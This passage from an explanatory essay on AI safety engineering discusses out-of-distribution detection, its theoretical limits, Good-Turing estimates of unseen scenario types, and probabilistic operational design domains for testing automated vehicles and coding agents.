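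The black ceiling example comes from work on a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings make such networks very uncertain, although the colour has nothing to do with collisions. The collapsed lung example shows the opposite mistake. Patients without drains were already in the dataset, and their X-rays look ordinary, so a detector is unlikely to flag them.

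False alarms can far outnumber correct ones when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the rest. It gives 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it.

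One remedy is to have the detector ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task, such as ceilings. Engineers then have to work out what is relevant, and they may leave out the variable that later causes a failure. Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones are also hard to detect. The review cites an experiment in which CLIP detected such inputs with over 90% accuracy, but the researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar classes. In CoinRun, an agent that used a detector to decide when to ask a mentor for help did no better than one that asked at random.

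### Why no detector works everywhere

These might be weaknesses of current methods. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked what any method could achieve if it learned from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, can get as close as we like to the best detector in its class for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

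They prove that this is impossible in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. A made-up example shows why. Familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs in use are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs could lie between 0.5 and 1, or they could all lie above 1.

| Rule | Errors in the first world | Errors in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything above 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
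| Flag everything above 1 | 50% | 0% |

The first rule is the best available in the first world, and the second rule is the best available in the second. But the training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both worlds, and more of them would not help. An algorithm that chooses either rule is 25 percentage points worse than the best rule in one of the worlds. If it chooses at random, it is still at least 12.5 points worse on average in one of them. The argument has the same form as the proof that no algorithm can reliably adapt to unlabelled inputs.

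The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that even when the two kinds of input never overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are more than 10^240 possible grey images of just 10 by 10 pixels, so the amount of data required could be hopelessly large.

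The results are less discouraging when developers can narrow down which unfamiliar inputs to expect. Fang and colleagues find that detecting unfamiliar images is learnable if they differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that different situations need different detection algorithms. A developer therefore has to know something about the unfamiliar inputs before choosing a detector.

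Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the existing theory is too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They drop the requirement that the same amount of training data be enough in every case, and several of the negative results then become positive. This helps in the long run, but a developer can't tell when there is enough data if the amount needed depends on facts they don't know.

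### How much have the tests missed?

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls it inherently impossible to define an ODD that describes every situation a vehicle will meet. Engineers can still assess whether a list of situations is complete enough, for example by estimating how likely the next case is to be of a type that never appeared in testing.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this kind of problem while breaking the Enigma codes in the Second World War, as *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) recounts. Their estimate is

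chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of cases).

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 test scenes into types and find 40 types that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next scene belongs to a type they have never tested is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so they should expect about four such scenes in the next 1,000.

To see why types seen once are informative, let pᵢ be the probability of type i and n the number of cases. The chance that type i occurs exactly once is n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding up over all types and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate:

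Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).

This is exactly the chance that a new case belongs to a type absent from n − 1 earlier cases.

The estimate is right on average, but a guarantee is much weaker. *The Voice of Optimization* uses a general bound that, with confidence 1 − β, adds at most

(2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/β) / n).

With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this margin is about 9.2 percentage points, so the engineers could guarantee only that the chance is below 9.6%.

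A developer who recalculates the estimate every day and stops testing the first time it looks good enough will often stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide a bound that stays valid whatever rule the developer uses to decide when to stop. They count only new types of failure and treat the tests as a series of bets.

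In a simplified version, the developer starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below 1%. Each test without one multiplies the money by 1.01, and each test with one multiplies it by 0.01. If the true chance is 1% or more, the bet is fair at best, so the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If it does reach $20, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%. This takes about 300 tests in a row without a new type of failure. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that new types of failure found early don't ruin the result.

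Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify only that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10%. This was a favourable case, because the researchers drew both the tests and the "deployment" from the same collection.

### When the estimate goes wrong

In practice, the mix of cases changes between testing and use. In the first section's invented example, a rare feature is a hundred times as common in a new city as on the test routes. If none of the test scenes happened to include the feature, scenes with it would alone make up 1% of what the car meets in the new city, more than double the 0.4% estimated for all unseen types together. Li and colleagues can correct for a different mix by reweighting the tests, but this requires knowing how common each kind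 of case is in use, which nobody knows for a variable that isn't on the list.

The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the scenes. If they file all 10,000 under "dry daylight, urban road", there is one type, seen many times, and the estimate is zero. If they treat each scene as its own type, every type occurs once and the estimate is 100%. The estimate is useful only if the types separate scenes that the model handles differently. If someone files a scene with the dangerous feature under "ordinary", it will never count as new.

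*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect with recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. A type counts as a blind spot if it has fewer than a chosen number of examples. The share of data in blind spots rose with each addition, although the recordings were the same, because the finer sorting revealed gaps that the coarser sorting had hidden.

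Pal and colleagues also report that about 95% of the data fell into types with fewer than five examples, both in a finely sorted set of sensor recordings and in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They take this match as evidence of a general property of machine learning. The evidence is weak because they chose how finely to sort the recordings, and the figure depends on that choice.

Li and colleagues suggest a more practical definition, which counts a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. This ties the types of failure to something engineers can act on, but it still gives a missed semicolon and a deleted database equal weight. They also concede that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from very rare events if the harm has no upper limit.

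### Giving each condition a probability

These estimates assume that the tests resemble deployment. Wiesbrock's proposal from the first section, to attach probabilities to an ODD, is meant to ensure that they do. Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON.

Writing down a probability for every combination of conditions would be impractical, since ten variables with four values each have 1,048,576 combinations. Engineers instead specify how common each value is overall, which takes only 30 numbers here, and add rules for how the variables depend on each other, such as summer usually being warmer than winter. Algorithms then fill in a full set of probabilities consistent with both. Test teams can also calculate how many cases they need. For example, 2,995 representative tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in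 1,000.

The proposal also includes a rule for when to stop dividing conditions more finely. Wiesbrock calls it a uniformity hypothesis, which in software testing traditionally means that a system treats all inputs in one category alike. If the hypothesis is true, failure doesn't depend on anything outside the list, which is one of the first section's two conditions for a list to suffice. But it may be false even when it looks reasonable, as it would have for chest X-rays until someone separated the patients with drains from those without.

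A PEON is most useful for noticing changes in how often declared conditions occur, because engineers can compare its probabilities with operating records. Engineers can also revise the conditions themselves after deployment. *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features* (Salvi, Weiß and Trapp, 2024) proposes doing this semi-automatically, by observing where a driving feature meets its requirements and generating new ODD statements from the results. In a case study of a lane-change assistant, the method allowed use in a broader ODD, with a reported 55% improvement in scalability. The method describes each situation in terms that people can understand, so someone still has to choose those terms.
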